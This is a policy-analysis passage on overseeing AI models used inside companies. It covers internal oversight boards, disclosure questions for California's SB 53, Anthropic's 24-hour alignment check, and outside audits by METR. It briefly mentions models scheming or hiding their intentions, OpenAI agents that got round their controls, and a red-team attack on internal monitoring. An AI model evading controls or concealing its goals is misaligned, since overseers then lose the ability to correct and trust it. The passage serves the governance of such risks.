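A supervisor who looks only at releases would miss models that never leave the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended two bodies to oversee these models, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. They would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules. The company would test a highly advanced model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) before staff could use it, and would limit who had access.

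A board knows less than the people running the systems. Having two bodies could help, since a specialist team could keep the board informed. But the board would depend on what the team chose to pass on, and could be as uninformed as the leaders who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026.

The board's remit should mention tests explicitly. Someone at OpenAI could have argued that its hacking tests were model evaluations rather than internal deployment, and so didn't need such a board's approval.

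No large developer appears to have created a board like this, but Anthropic has taken a narrower step. According to Charnock and colleagues, it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use the model widely. That at least makes internal use a separate decision, although a day is very little time to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions.

### What companies should disclose about internal use

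Under SB 53, large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't specify what information about the models these should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for companies to answer, about the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would apply the questions to any model doing sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if customers can use the same model. They give priority to four:

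- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards does the company use?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first question would have been useful at OpenAI before June 2026, because to answer it the company would have had to decide in advance what staff should do about agents that got round their controls. The answer to the last question would show how far a company lets models approve each other's work, as Anthropic does with some changes to Claude Code.

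Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Companies might object that their answers would help competitors or attackers and could lead rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They have a weaker response to the worry that companies will avoid investigating their own practices so that they have nothing bad to report. Confidential reviews would reduce embarrassment, but a regulator could still act on what it read.

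Outsiders also need a way to check the answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Companies already publish some of the requested information voluntarily. For example, OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has reported how much Mythos Preview increased its staff's productivity.

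The governance questions cover which uses a company prohibits, who has access to its models and how often it reviews its rules. The company could answer all 15 questions without saying who approved a model's internal use or who could have refused.
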